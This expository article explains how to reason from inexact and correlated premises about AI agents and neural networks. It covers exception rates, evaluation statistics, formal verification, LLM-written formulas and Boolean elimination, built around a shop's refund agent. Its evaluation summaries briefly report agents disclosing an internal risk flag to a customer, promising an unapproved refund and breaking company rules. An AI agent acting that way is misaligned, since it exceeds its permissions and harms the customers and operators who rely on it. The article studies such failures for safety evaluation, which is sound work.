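# Logical inference from inexact and dependent premises about the behaviour of learned AI systems

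## Premises about a learned system and the ways they are inexact

Logical inference derives conclusions from premises, which are statements taken as given. Textbook premises are exact, such as "every member of this class belongs to that one", but statements about AI systems seldom are. "The agent flags fraudulent requests" may hold for nearly all such requests, "the distance estimate is within two metres" allows for an error, and "the reply is polite" fits some replies better than others. Failures also tend to occur together, because one unusual input can disrupt several parts of a system at once. The conclusions that such premises support depend on how each premise is inexact and how their failures overlap.

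A *learned system* is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples are a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of weighted sums, and an agent that uses a language model to read requests in ordinary language and act on them through software tools. A *premise* here is a statement about the behaviour of such a system that one takes as given in an inference.

### Why the description comes from outside

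Engineers can read the rules in conventional software because a programmer wrote them, whereas training a network produces only weights. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) points out that a network still follows a precise sequence of instructions. Bollig adds that it is extremely hard to write down the conditions under which a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network.

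Even tiny networks are difficult to interpret. Bollig prints one with two inputs, three intermediate units and nine weights, along with three of its results. The output is 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These results fit the rule that the network returns the larger input to within 0.25, but the rule fails for the inputs 100 and 0, where the output is 107.9. Algebra gives a statement without exceptions over a smaller region. Each intermediate unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. If neither input is negative and the second is at least as large as the first, the third unit always outputs zero, and the network's output equals 0.9972 times the second input, minus 0.0048 times the first, plus 0.07. If both inputs are also at most 100, the output is therefore within 0.69 of the larger one. This region excludes the inputs 100 and 0.

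Networks in use are far too large for such hand calculation, so people describe them with tests, machine-made proofs about limited regions, and written rules. A test checks one input (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026), while a safety claim usually concerns every input that may arise. A test shows even less about a language-model agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with random sampling switched off where the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and many were sensitive to a rewording that kept the meaning. Below, a *case* therefore means a single run on a single request.

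Proofs cover every input in a stated region. Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that the network f gives the same answer to an input x and to any input that differs from x by at most ε. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) writes this as "for all x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′)". The property concerns only the neighbourhood of one input, and the shared answer could still be wrong. Attempts to prove it can also fail. Marabou, the verification program used in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), returns a guarantee, a concrete violation or "inconclusive".

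A successful proof is still a proof about a model of the system. Alberti and colleagues observe that most tools reason with real numbers, whereas networks compute with rounded ones, often after other code has rescaled the inputs. The system's surroundings must also be modelled, and in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) doubted that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. They proposed stating exact requirements for the whole system and accepting a "likely specification" for the learned part.

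Written rules are universal in form, but they state only what a system ought to do. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent's instructions include the company's rules word for word, and an agent that breaks any of them gets no credit for the task. Agents still break them, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) works through one such failure. Newer models still fail some tasks in the benchmark's successor. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, the best of eight models on telephone-support tasks, solved 74.6% of them in all three attempts, and 82.5% when a separate program checked selected actions first. The main failure there is giving up too early, which is less serious than taking a forbidden action but still makes a premise such as "the agent completes the required steps" false.

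### A refund agent and its three premises

Take an agent that handles refund requests for a shop. Four terms describe each case:

- f: the request is fraudulent
- d: the agent flags it
- e: the agent escalates it to a person
- p: the agent pays it without approval

The premises are "if f then d", "if d then e" and "if e then not p". Testers have tried agents with similar duties. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in which the customer's record carries an internal risk flag and company policy then requires escalation to a supervisor. In one run, the model's reasoning text included the instruction to keep the flag from the customer, but its message to the customer listed the flag. A task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026)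 is closer to p. Larger refunds in that task need an approval from the finance department, but no such approval exists, and one wrong reply promises the refund anyway.

Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are true, however implausible the premises are. Franz and Picard (2026), in *On the Algebraic Structure of Lewis Carroll's Logic*, give the example that if all cats understand French and some chickens are cats, then some chickens understand French. But if a premise is false, an entailed conclusion may be true or false, and premises about learned systems will be false in some cases.

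Logicians usually read "if a then b" as the *material conditional*, "not a, or b", which is false only when a is true and b is false. Franz and Picard write it as the equation ab′ = 0, where 1 means true, 0 means false and b′ means "not b". On this reading, "if f then d" is true of every honest request, whether or not the agent flags it.

Attaching numbers to premises requires a *distribution*, which specifies how often each kind of case occurs, for instance among all the refund requests in a year. An *event* is a set of cases, such as the fraudulent ones, and its probability is its share of the distribution. The *exception rate* of a premise is the probability that the premise is false. The refund agent's exception rates are stipulated as shares of all requests, including honest ones.

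| Premise | Fails when the request is | Holds in | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If f then d | fraudulent and unflagged | 98% | 2% |
| If d then e | flagged and not escalated | 97% | 3% |
| If e then not p | escalated and still paid without approval | 99% | 1% |

The 98% in the first row is the share of all requests for which "if f then d" holds, not the share of fraudulent requests that the agent flags. The share of fraudulent requests flagged is a *conditional probability*, P(d | f) = P(f and d) / P(f). The exception rate in the table is P(f) × (1 − P(d | f)), so the same 2% can occur with very different values of P(d | f). If a fifth of all requests were fraudulent, the agent would be flagging 90% of the fraudulent ones. If only 2% were fraudulent, an agent that never flagged anything would still satisfy "if f then d" in 98% of cases.

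The choice of reading also changes published scores. Baek and colleagues use the conditional reading. They mark a safety criterion "not applicable" when the action it concerns never took place, and leave it out of the safety score. A criterion about the content of an email, for example, does not apply if the agent sent no email. One model in the Korean runs met 227 of the 283 criteria that applied, or 80.2%, while another 67 did not apply. Material conditionals would count those 67 as true, raising the score to 294 out of 350, or 84%. The material reading thus raises the score of an agent that gets little done. The conditional reading can also make such an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that often fails before the risky steps is scored only on the smaller set of criteria that still apply, so the two institutes also report how often criteria do not apply.

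### Four kinds of inexactness

A premise with *exceptions* is clearly true or clearly false in each case, and its number measures how often it is true. For example, the compliance score of Rabanser and colleagues is the fraction of tasks in which a language model, acting as judge, finds no broken constraint. In their customer-service tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Such a rate does not measure how severe the exceptions are, which Rabanser and colleagues score separately.

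In a premise with a *tolerance*, the number limits the size of an error. One specification in Alberti and colleagues concerns two networks that each take five inputs between 0 and 1, and it requires their first outputs to differ by at most 0.125. This may well hold for every permitted input, but the agreement between the two networks is inexact. A premise can have both a tolerance and exceptions, as in "the distance estimate is within two metres in 99% of images".

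A premise can be inexact because its words are *vague*. In their criteria, the Singapore and Korean institutes preferred "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to "No sensitive information was disclosed in any email", an API key being a password that one program uses to reach another. Whether an email contains a key is a matter of fact, but whether a remark that a customer has been unwell counts as sensitive may have no yes-or-no answer, even for someone who has read the whole email. A *degree of truth*, a number from 0 to 1, records how far a word such as "sensitive" applies. It is not a probability. A degree of 0.6 does not mean that the remark is fully sensitive in six cases out of ten, or that anybody is unsure what the email contains. The institutes' wording makes judging easier, but the claim is narrower, since an email without keys can still reveal a diagnosis.

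Finally, the rate itself may be *uncertain*, because it is an estimate from a limited number of tests. The usual error bar for a proportion θ from N tests, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), is a multiple of √(θ(1 − θ)/N). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it shrinks to zero when a system passes every test. In the joint evaluation, one model met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 of the Singapore institute's runs on the six scenarios that Singapore designed, so the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 94% to 100%. The Korean institute then ran the same scenarios on its own software, and one run in 60 failed.

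The difference is large in small samples. In a comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), an ordinary t-interval from 15 yes-or-no tests contained the true rate 72% of the time, and the Wilson interval 96%. But no interval helps if the tests come from the wrong population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. A premise about next year's refund requests concerns accuracy over the wider universe.

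### Logical and statistical dependence

Premises are *logically dependent* when their content alone connects them, either because one follows from the others or because two of them cannot both be false. In a scheduling task from Baek and colleagues, the correctness criterion is that the agent invited all five named people, and the safety criterion is that it invited all five and no one else. The safety criterion entails the correctness criterion, so counting a pass on both as two separate successes overstates the evidence.

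The refund premises are an example of the other form. No request can be an exception to both "if f then d" and "if d then e", however the agent behaves, because the first fails only on requests that the agent did not flag and the second only on requests that it did. Nor can a request be an exception to both "if d then e" and "if e then not p", because the first fails only without an escalation and the second only with one.

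Two events are *statistically dependent* when the probability that both occur differs from the product of their separate probabilities. The first and third refund premises both fail if the agent overlooks a fraud, escalates the request for some unrelated reason, and then pays without waiting for an answer. If the two failures were independent, this would happen in 0.02 × 0.01 of all cases, or two requests in 10,000. A common cause, such as a language that the underlying model handles badly, could make it much more frequent, and a reader could not tell this from the wording of the premises. Logical dependence can also produce statistical dependence. The probability that the first two premises both fail is zero, while the product of their exception rates is 0.0006.

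Test cases can also depend on one another. Bowyer and colleagues discuss reading tests with several questions about each passage, where a hard passage lowers the scores on all its questions, so a hundred questions carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones. The 60 runs behind the perfect safety score were ten repetitions of six scenarios, so the interval from 94% to 100% is probably too narrow. Dependence between test cases affects how precisely we can estimate an exception rate, while dependence between the failures of different premises affects what we can infer from the rates, even when we know them exactly.

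### The question about fraudulent payments

The shop's main concern is how often the agent pays a fraudulent request without approval. That question does not involve the terms d and e, so answering it requires elimination, which means deriving what the premises imply about f and p alone. It also requires a way to determine how the exception rates of 2%, 3% and 1% affect the conclusion. The answer may be a share of all requests or a share of the fraudulent ones. The table does not give the proportion of requests that are fraudulent or how often the first and third premises fail together.

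## Turning written rules into formal premises

The three refund premises are already formulas, but a shop writes its instructions in ordinary sentences. Someone has to translate each sentence into a formula, and the translator's choices affect what the premise entails and how often it fails.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the shop's instructions include this rule: "Do not pay escalated refunds or refunds above 200 euros unless a person has approved them." The translator must first decide what counts as a case. If a case is one run on one request, the formula can only describe single requests. If a customer then splits a 300-euro refund into two requests of 150 euros, an agent can pay both without approval and stay within the 200-euro limit. A shop that wants to prevent this needs a rule about orders or customers. The word "all" can leave the choice unclear, since "approve all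 refunds above 200 euros" may refer to each refund or to a customer's refunds taken together.

The next step is to name the terms. The letter e already stands for "the agent escalates the request to a person", and the rule needs three more:

- h: the refund is above 200 euros
- q: the agent pays it
- a: a person approved the payment beforehand

The earlier term p, "the agent pays it without approval", is then short for "q and not a".

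The translator must also settle the scope of "unless". On a wide reading, approval permits the payment of both kinds of refund. On a narrow reading, approval matters only for the large ones, and the agent never pays an escalated refund at all, perhaps because the staff settle those themselves. The formulas are:

- Wide: if (e or h) and not a, then not q.
- Narrow: if e then not q; and if h and not a, then not q.

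Both readings entail "if e then not p", the third refund premise, but only the narrow reading entails "if e then not q". The readings differ only on requests that the agent escalates, a person approves and the agent then pays, so the choice between them matters more when such requests are common. Suppose 1% of all requests are exceptions to the third premise and the agent pays another 4% after escalation and approval. Then "if e then not p" would fail for 1% of requests and "if e then not q" for 5%, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

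"Unless" also leaves open whether the agent must pay once a person has approved. If it must, the translator has to add "if e and a, then q", and an approved refund that the agent fails to pay counts as an exception. The "or" in the rule is easier to translate. A request can be both escalated and large, and nobody would want the rule to stop applying to those requests, so "or" must allow both. Other sentences are less clear, and Lewis Carroll's problem about pets raises the same question about "or".

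Finally, each term needs something in the system that shows whether it is true. A call to the flagging tool can show d, "the agent flags the request". A ticket in the staff's queue can show e, a successful payment call can show q, and an entry under a staff member's login can show a. No log entry corresponds to f, "the request is fraudulent". The shop may learn about a fraud months later or never, so it can test "if f then d" only on requests it has established to be fraudulent or legitimate. The shop also has to decide what counts as q. If q requires a payment call, an agent that only promises an unapproved refund, as in the enterprise task described earlier, breaks no rule about paying, even though the customer has the promise in writing.

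### Formulas written by language models

In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models translate sentences into formulas. A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural network with a formula that the outputs should satisfy. In their example, the input is a road scene and the formula is "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". One method, the semantic probabilistic layer, gives probability zero to every output that breaks the formula and scales up the rest. If the network had put a total probability of 0.3 on such outputs, the layer would divide the other probabilities by 0.7. With this layer, the predictor never breaks its formula, so any violations of the intended rule come from the translation.

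The benchmark has 18 tasks with 9 to 102 variables each, including driving scenes, sudoku and sums of handwritten digits. The researchers tested eleven open-weight models with 8 to 117 billion parameters. Each prompt listed all the variables with their names and meanings, so the models had to find the logical structure but not the terms. The models could also correct their syntax after an error message.

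Bortolotti and colleagues checked each formula against the reference by testing whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies one but not the other. A *permissive* formula accepts every valid assignment (one that satisfies the reference) and some invalid ones. A *strict* formula accepts only valid assignments but misses some, and an *incomparable* formula accepts some invalid assignments and misses some valid ones. They also counted the assignments that satisfy each formula, exactly for tasks with up to 20 variables and approximately for larger ones. Precision is the share of accepted assignments that are valid, recall is the share of valid assignments that are accepted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

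In the refund rule, the terms e, h, q and a have 16 combinations. The wide reading accepts 13 of them, and the narrow reading accepts 11 of those 13. If the shop meant the narrow reading and a model wrote the wide one, the formula would be permissive, with a recall of 100%, a precision of 11/13 (85%) and an F1 of 0.92. These scores weight every combination equally, so they would be the same whether the two combinations the model got wrong made up 4% of the shop's requests or none of them.

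The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, reached an average F1 of 0.786 on the 18 tasks when the prompts described the constraints in detail, and the weakest reached 0.040. More than half of the weakest model's formulas did not parse. Scores also depended on the material and the output format. The strongest model scored 0.963 on 1,041 short logic puzzles, which state one condition per sentence, but only 0.324 on 85 scheduling and combinatorial problems. On the 18 tasks, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.954 when it wrote its constraints with the Python library CPMpy, and 0.604 when it wrote plain formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The study did not include the leading commercial models, so these scores do not measure the best that language models can do.

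The researchers then trained predictors on formulas that three of the models had written with CPMpy when prompted to reason step by step. They measured *consistency*, the share of predictions on unseen test data that satisfy the reference formula. Given detailed descriptions, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of them were equivalent to the reference. Predictors trained on any usable formula from the three models had 100% consistency, even when the formula was wrong.

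Less detailed descriptions gave worse results. Only 9 of the 16 usable formulas from gpt-oss-120b, 7 of 12 from olmo3-32b-think and 6 of 12 from qwen3-8b were equivalent to the reference. The table shows some of the formulas that were not equivalent. The ratio compares the number of assignments the formula accepts with the number the reference accepts, and the last two columns compare the predictor with one trained on the reference formula.

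| Formula | Task and model | Ratio | Change in consistency | Change in prediction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Patterns of shapes, gpt-oss-120b | 0.02 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Permissive | Small photographs, olmo3-32b-think | 19.25 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Incomparable | Chest X-rays, olmo3-32b-think | 1.00 | −0.35 | −0.54 |
| Incomparable | Road scenes, qwen3-8b | 7.81 | −1.00 | −0.28 |

A strict formula cannot lower consistency, because every output that satisfies it also satisfies the reference. It harms the predictions instead, because the layer gives probability zero to correct answers that the formula wrongly excludes. A permissive formula could lower consistency, but in these tests it did not. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learns from the training data to avoid the extra outputs. Consistency held on familiar inputs, but the layer no longer guarantees it for unusual ones.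 With the incomparable formula for road scenes, no prediction by the qwen3-8b version satisfied the reference. The X-ray formula accepted about as many assignments as the reference, but not the same ones, so equal counts do not establish equivalence.

Some of the lost accuracy had another cause, since F1 on sudoku fell by 0.23 to 0.49 although all three formulas were equivalent to the reference. The consistency figures exclude formulas that the researchers could not use, most of which omitted some variables. In a task about multiplying two digits, qwen3-8b left out 45 of the 102 variables, all for products such as 11, 13 and 17 that no two digits can produce. A person might not think to mention that these products are impossible, but unless the formula rules them out, the predictor may output them. Written policies also leave out obvious facts, such as that an approval for one refund does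 not cover another.

### Terms of the problem and inputs of a network

The models in that study were given their terms. Terms are harder to define for a neural network, because engineers write requirements in metres or euros while the network receives a list of rescaled numbers. If a fraud-scoring network takes amounts of up to 10,000 euros, scaled to between 0 and 1, then "above 200 euros" becomes "above 0.02". An image network may take tens of thousands of such numbers, none of which means anything to a reader.

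*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) presents a language for writing requirements in the terms of the problem. Its example is a simulated car on a straight road six metres wide, with a crosswind. A small network takes the current and previous measurements of the car's distance from the centre line and outputs a change in the car's sideways speed. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

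Their proof has three steps:

1. Any controller that meets a certain requirement in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets a matching requirement on its scaled inputs also meets the requirement in metres, once the scaling is taken into account.
3. The trained network meets the requirement on its scaled inputs.

People can prove the claim about the road in an interactive prover, a program that checks each step of a human-written proof. Automatic provers are better suited to the claim about the trained network. They have handled networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network verified purely inside an interactive prover has a few hundred. Neither kind of prover is suited to linking metres to the network's scaled inputs, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for doing so the *embedding gap*. Engineers usually write the requirement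 separately for training, for the automatic prover and for the interactive prover, then judge informally that the three versions agree.

A Vehicle specification states the requirement once. It declares a network by the shape of its inputs and outputs, defines the scaling as an ordinary function, and marks the statement to prove as a property. For the car, let r be the current reading, s the previous one and y the network's output. Whenever r and s lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, y + 2r − s must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The 3.25 is the sensor error plus half the road's width.

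The compiler translates this into searches for a counterexample. The scaling maps −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1, so r = 8x₀ − 4 and s = 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are the network's inputs. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substitution turns y + 2r − s into 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4, so the network breaks the requirement if 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y is at most 2.75 or at least 5.25. Vehicle sends these two conditions as queries to the verifier Marabou. If neither has a solution within the limits, the requirement holds for every permitted pair of readings. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres. An engineer who knows the road can check the original limit of 3.25 metres, but would be unlikely to spot a mistake in the translated limit of 5.25.

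Vehicle also compiles the same specification to a loss function, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the property. Training to reduce this loss makes the network more likely to satisfy the property but does not guarantee it, so the network still has to pass verification afterwards. For the interactive prover Agda, Vehicle writes the property as a statement that the proof about the car can use. Agda relies on Vehicle's stored result instead of checking the network itself. It also relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the network's file. If someone retrains the network, the hash changes and the proof fails until Vehicle has verified the new version.

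Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations for training and for the verifier preserve the meaning of a specification, but they have not proved this for the translation to Agda. Vehicle also cannot verify more than Marabou can. It rejects requirements that have non-linear terms or that mix "for every" with "there is". The car is a toy example, as its designers acknowledge. The method also needs a precise requirement, which is rare for images and ordinary language, so Vehicle cannot close the gap for "if f then d" when a language model reads the request. The terms of the refund agent have to come from records and messages.

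### Claims that rest on records and messages

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. A message saying that a person has approved a refund is not itself an approval, just as Magritte's painting of a pipe, to which the title refers, is not a pipe.

Their framework uses rules to derive claims from facts. It derives a claim and its negation separately, so the facts and rules may support the claim, refute it, do both or do neither. For example, a shop's records can contain both an approval and a later refusal of the same refund, or nothing about it. In formulas such as the wide reading, a can only be true or false, so the translator must decide what "not a" means when the records contain neither an approval nor a refusal. If it means "the records contain no approval", the rule forbids payment until someone approves the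 refund. If it means "the records contain a refusal", the rule allows the agent to pay an escalated refund that nobody has looked at.

Software often stores fewer distinctions than the rules need. In the running example of Alglave and Cousot, an agent helps a user called Oma to renew her passport. Under one rule, any picture the app has seen is a candidate, and under another, any picture that has passed a check is usable. If the app stores "candidate" and "checked" as one status, "picture present", the two rules together imply that any picture the app has seen is usable. The shop would make the same mistake if it stored "approval requested" and "approval granted" as "approval on file". If every escalation triggers a request for approval, and granted approvals permit payment, the merged rules would permit the shop to pay every escalated refund.

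Merging keeps every conclusion, at least in merged form, but it can add new ones. Alglave and Cousot prove that it adds none, whatever the starting facts, exactly when every rule passes a test. If each of the rule's premises is replaced with any claim that the software stores under the same status, the original rules must still derive the rule's conclusion or a claim stored with it. The passport rules fail this test because "usable" no longer follows when "candidate" replaces "checked". Merging can also create contradictions. If a clear scan is usable and a blurred one is not, but the app stores both as the same thumbnail, its records will list that thumbnail as both usable and not usable.

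This test preserves all conclusions, but an application may only need correct answers about a few claims, such as "the agent may pay". Two kinds of approval could then share a status if exchanging one for the other never changes those answers. This is easy to check when every rule has a single premise, because we only need to compare what each of the two claims, and each of their negations, leads to by itself. It is harder when rules have two premises, because approval by a manager and approval by the finance department may be interchangeable until some rule combines one of them with "the customer lives abroad". The comparison therefore has to cover every possible set of other facts, and 30 claims give more than a billion sets.

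A merge is safe only if no set of facts produces different answers, so a single such set is enough to show that it is unsafe. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether a merge is safe is coNP-complete, even when no chain of rules leads back to its start and only one claim and its negation matter. So unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. Small rule sets can still be checked, and a designer who is unsure can keep the two claims separate.

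Even a correct record can go out of date. In the passport example, a check finds that Oma's draft is ready, and she then edits it. The result of the check stays in the agent's context (the text that the language model receives), but it is evidence only about the old draft. Alglave and Cousot therefore require the agent to cite events in a log as evidence, and a cited event counts only if no later event has invalidated it. The application must specify which events invalidate earlier ones, such as an edit to the form, a new picture or a withdrawn confirmation. In their worked example, a safeguard accepts the step that marks the original draft as ready and rejects the corresponding step after the edit. A neural component can also produce two different messages from the same context, one that the original draft is ready and one that the next draft is ready. The safeguard rejects the second message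 because no source supports it.

Unrecorded changes don't appear in a log, so the agent may have to check the facts again just before it acts. The framework also takes the meaning of messages and the application's policy as given. If a translator has misread the shop's rule, a safeguard built on this framework will enforce the wrong rule.

For the refund agent, the definition of a determines whether a stale approval counts. Suppose a manager approves an escalated refund of 40 euros, the customer then changes the amount to 400, and the agent pays. If a means "the context contains an approval", the payment satisfies "if e then not p". If a means "a person approved this request, and nothing in it has changed since", the payment is an exception. The 1% exception rate in the refund table includes such payments.

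## Eliminating terms from exact premises

Once the shop has settled what f, d, e and p stand for, it can eliminate d and e to find what its three premises imply about fraud and payment alone. Suppose for now that the premises have no exceptions, so that "if f then d", "if d then e" and "if e then not p" hold for every request. The shop can then calculate the answer by any of several methods.

### Boole's rule

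The oldest method comes from George Boole's mid-nineteenth-century algebra of logic. It eliminates a term x from a formula G by joining two copies of G with "or", one with x set to false and the other with x set to true. The new formula does not contain x, and it is true exactly when at least one value of x would make G true. The method works only for terms with two values, so numerical quantities require other methods.

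We begin by eliminating d. The first premise is "not f, or d" and the second is "not d, or e". The third does not contain d, so it is the same in both copies and we can set it aside for now.

- With d false, the first premise becomes "not f" and the second is true.
- With d true, the first premise is true and the second becomes "e".

Joining the two gives "not f, or e", which means "if f then e". We then eliminate e from this result and the third premise, "not e, or not p".

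- With e false, what remains is "not f".
- With e true, what remains is "not p".

The result is "not f, or not p". The agent never pays a fraudulent request without approval.

The rule loses no information about the remaining terms. Suppose G entails a statement A that does not contain x. Whenever the new formula is true, some value of x makes G true, and A is then true. Since A does not depend on x, the new formula also entails A. The rule also adds no information, because whenever G is true, one of the two copies is true, so the new formula is true.

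The refund premises contain only four terms, so we can check them by listing all 16 combinations of true and false. Five combinations satisfy all three premises, and together they include every pair of values for f and p except both true. "Not both f and p" is therefore everything the premises imply about these two terms. The premises do not imply that any request is fraudulent, or that the agent ever pays one.

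### Carroll's equations and resolution

Lewis Carroll stated premises as products equal to zero, which he marked with a subscript 0, as in fd′₀. Franz and Picard write equations instead, so the refund premises are fd′ = 0, de′ = 0 and ep = 0. To find fp, we split it into the cases d and d′. The product fpd′ is 0 because fd′ = 0. We then split fpd into the cases e and e′. The product fpde′ is 0 because de′ = 0, and fpde is 0 because ep = 0. Every case is 0, so fp = 0.

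One of Carroll's own puzzles has the same form. Its premises are that babies are illogical, that illogical persons are despised, and that nobody who can manage a crocodile is despised. It follows that babies cannot manage crocodiles. Babies correspond to fraudulent requests, and managing a crocodile corresponds to payment without approval.

*Resolution*, a third method, works on *clauses*, which are terms and negated terms joined by "or". From "A or x" and "B or not x" it derives "A or B". The first two refund premises give "not f, or e", which with the third premise gives "not f, or not p". We eliminate x completely by deriving every clause this step allows on x, then deleting all clauses that contain x.

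The three methods agree in general. Suppose the clauses with x are "A₁ or x" to "Aₘ or x", and the clauses with its negation are "B₁ or not x" to "Bₙ or not x". If x is false, all the A's must hold, and if x is true, all the B's must hold. Boole's rule therefore gives "all the A's, or all the B's". This is equivalent to having "Aᵢ or Bⱼ" for every i and j, and these are the clauses that resolution derives. Carroll's equations are another way to write clauses, since fd′ = 0 and "not f, or d" both exclude f without d.

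A program can thus use whichever method suits the formula. *Computing with Logic as Operator Elimination* (Wernhard, 2011) describes ToyElim, a program that can use either resolution or splitting into true and false cases for the same task.

### Choosing the terms to keep

Carroll asks the solver for "the conclusion" without naming the terms it should contain. Franz and Picard reconstruct his rule for choosing them. A term that occurs both plain and primed in the equations is an *eliminand*, which the solver removes. A term that occurs in only one form is a *retinend*, which the solver keeps. In the refund equations, d and e occur in both forms while f and p occur only plain, so the solver keeps f and p, which happen to be the two terms that matter to the shop.

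As far as Franz and Picard know, Carroll never defined a complete conclusion. They propose the sharpest one, which consists of all the products of kept terms that the premises force to be zero, except those that stay zero when a factor is removed. The product fp must be 0. If f and p were both 1, fd′ = 0 would force d to be 1 and ep = 0 would force e to be 0, so de′ would be 1, which contradicts the second premise. Neither factor can be removed, because the premises allow f to be 1 when d and e are 1 and p is 0, and they allow p to be 1 when the other three are 0. Adding factors gives weaker conclusions. For example, if h means that the refund is above 200 euros, fph = 0 follows from fp = 0.

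A conclusion that is not the sharpest can be almost uninformative. One of Carroll's puzzles has 20 premises about Froggy. Using Carroll's own method, Graham Hawker derived that four things cannot hold together: the time is now, Froggy's hair is not out of curl, he does not intend to go courting, and his mother permits him to go. But one premise is that his hair is out of curl now, which alone entails this conclusion. Franz and Picard find that his mother does not permit him to go now. This follows from just two premises, that Froggy has put away his gorgeous waistcoat and that he wears it whenever she lets him go.

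Carroll's rule also depends on how the premises are worded. Suppose someone replaces ep = 0 with the two equations epf = 0 and epf′ = 0. Together these are equivalent to the original, since f is either true or false. But f now occurs both with and without a prime, so the rule eliminates it and keeps only p. The premises do not force p to be zero, so the puzzle no longer has a conclusion. Boole's rule avoids this problem because the person applying it decides which terms to remove.

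### Satisfiability solving

We can test whether the premises force a product to be zero by setting all its factors to 1 and checking whether any values of the other terms satisfy the premises. This is an instance of the *satisfiability problem* (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, but many solvers are fast in practice.

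When every premise links only two terms, the search is short because the sharpest conclusion consists of products of at most two factors. Premises with more terms require longer products. Franz and Picard's first program tries every product and every assignment, and can handle only small puzzles.

The program failed on a puzzle about a man's friends in London, one of the largest that Carroll left, with 50 premises in 52 terms. Carroll's rule keeps five terms, and fixing all five still leaves 2⁴⁷ assignments of the others, or about 140 trillion. Franz and Picard then used a DPLL solver, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Such a solver sets one term at a time, works out which other values this forces, and goes back to try the opposite value when it reaches a contradiction. With this solver, the program found the sharpest conclusion in less than two seconds on a standard laptop.

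The conclusion is two equations about old novelists among the London friends. One excludes those who do not wear a coat, and the other excludes those the narrator likes to walk with. Franz and Picard put this into words with "either … or", but both equations hold, so these friends all wear coats and he likes to walk with none of them. Translating a formula back into a sentence therefore needs as much checking as translating the sentence into a formula.

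### An added premise and a missing conclusion

Carroll's problem about pets has 17 premises in 20 terms. The program keeps the terms "fat", "dog", "old" and "lazy", and concludes that old fat dogs are lazy. The last premise is that unhealthy creatures are either large or thin. Franz and Picard first read "or" inclusively, so the premise excludes only unhealthy creatures that are small and fat. For the exclusive reading, they added an eighteenth equation that excludes unhealthy creatures that are large and thin. The program then reported no conclusion, and Franz and Picard suggested discarding the added equation.

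But an extra premise cannot cancel a conclusion that the others entail. If old fat dogs are lazy in every case that satisfies the first 17 premises, they are also lazy in every case that satisfies all 18. The extra premise only changes which terms are kept. In the first 17 equations "fat" occurs only in its plain form, but the eighteenth contains "thin", which stands for "not fat", so Carroll's rule now eliminates the term. The program then searches for a conclusion about dogs, age and laziness alone, and there is none. Applying Boole's rule to all 18 premises and keeping the original four terms still gives the old conclusion.

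The refund agent's premises will change as the shop edits its instructions. If the shop fixes f and p as the kept terms, adding a premise can strengthen the result but never weaken it. With Carroll's rule, adding a premise could remove the conclusion about fraudulent payments from the output even though the premises still entail it.

### Redundant premises

Another of Carroll's puzzles asks which premise is superfluous:

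1. Honest, industrious people are all healthy.
2. No grocer is healthy.
3. Industrious grocers are all honest.
4. Cyclists are all industrious.
5. Unhealthy cyclists are all dishonest.

The conclusion is that no grocer cycles. Franz and Picard show that it still follows without premise 1, and also without premise 5. The puzzle therefore has two answers, as John Cook Wilson noticed when Carroll sent it to him.

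Premise 5 can be dropped without losing any conclusions, because it follows from premises 1 and 4. Cyclists are industrious, so an honest cyclist must be healthy. Premise 1 does not follow from the other premises, which allow an honest, industrious and unhealthy person who is neither a grocer nor a cyclist. Dropping only premise 1 preserves the conclusion about grocers but loses others. Dropping both premises would lose that conclusion too, since premises 2, 3 and 4 allow an honest, industrious and unhealthy grocer who cycles.

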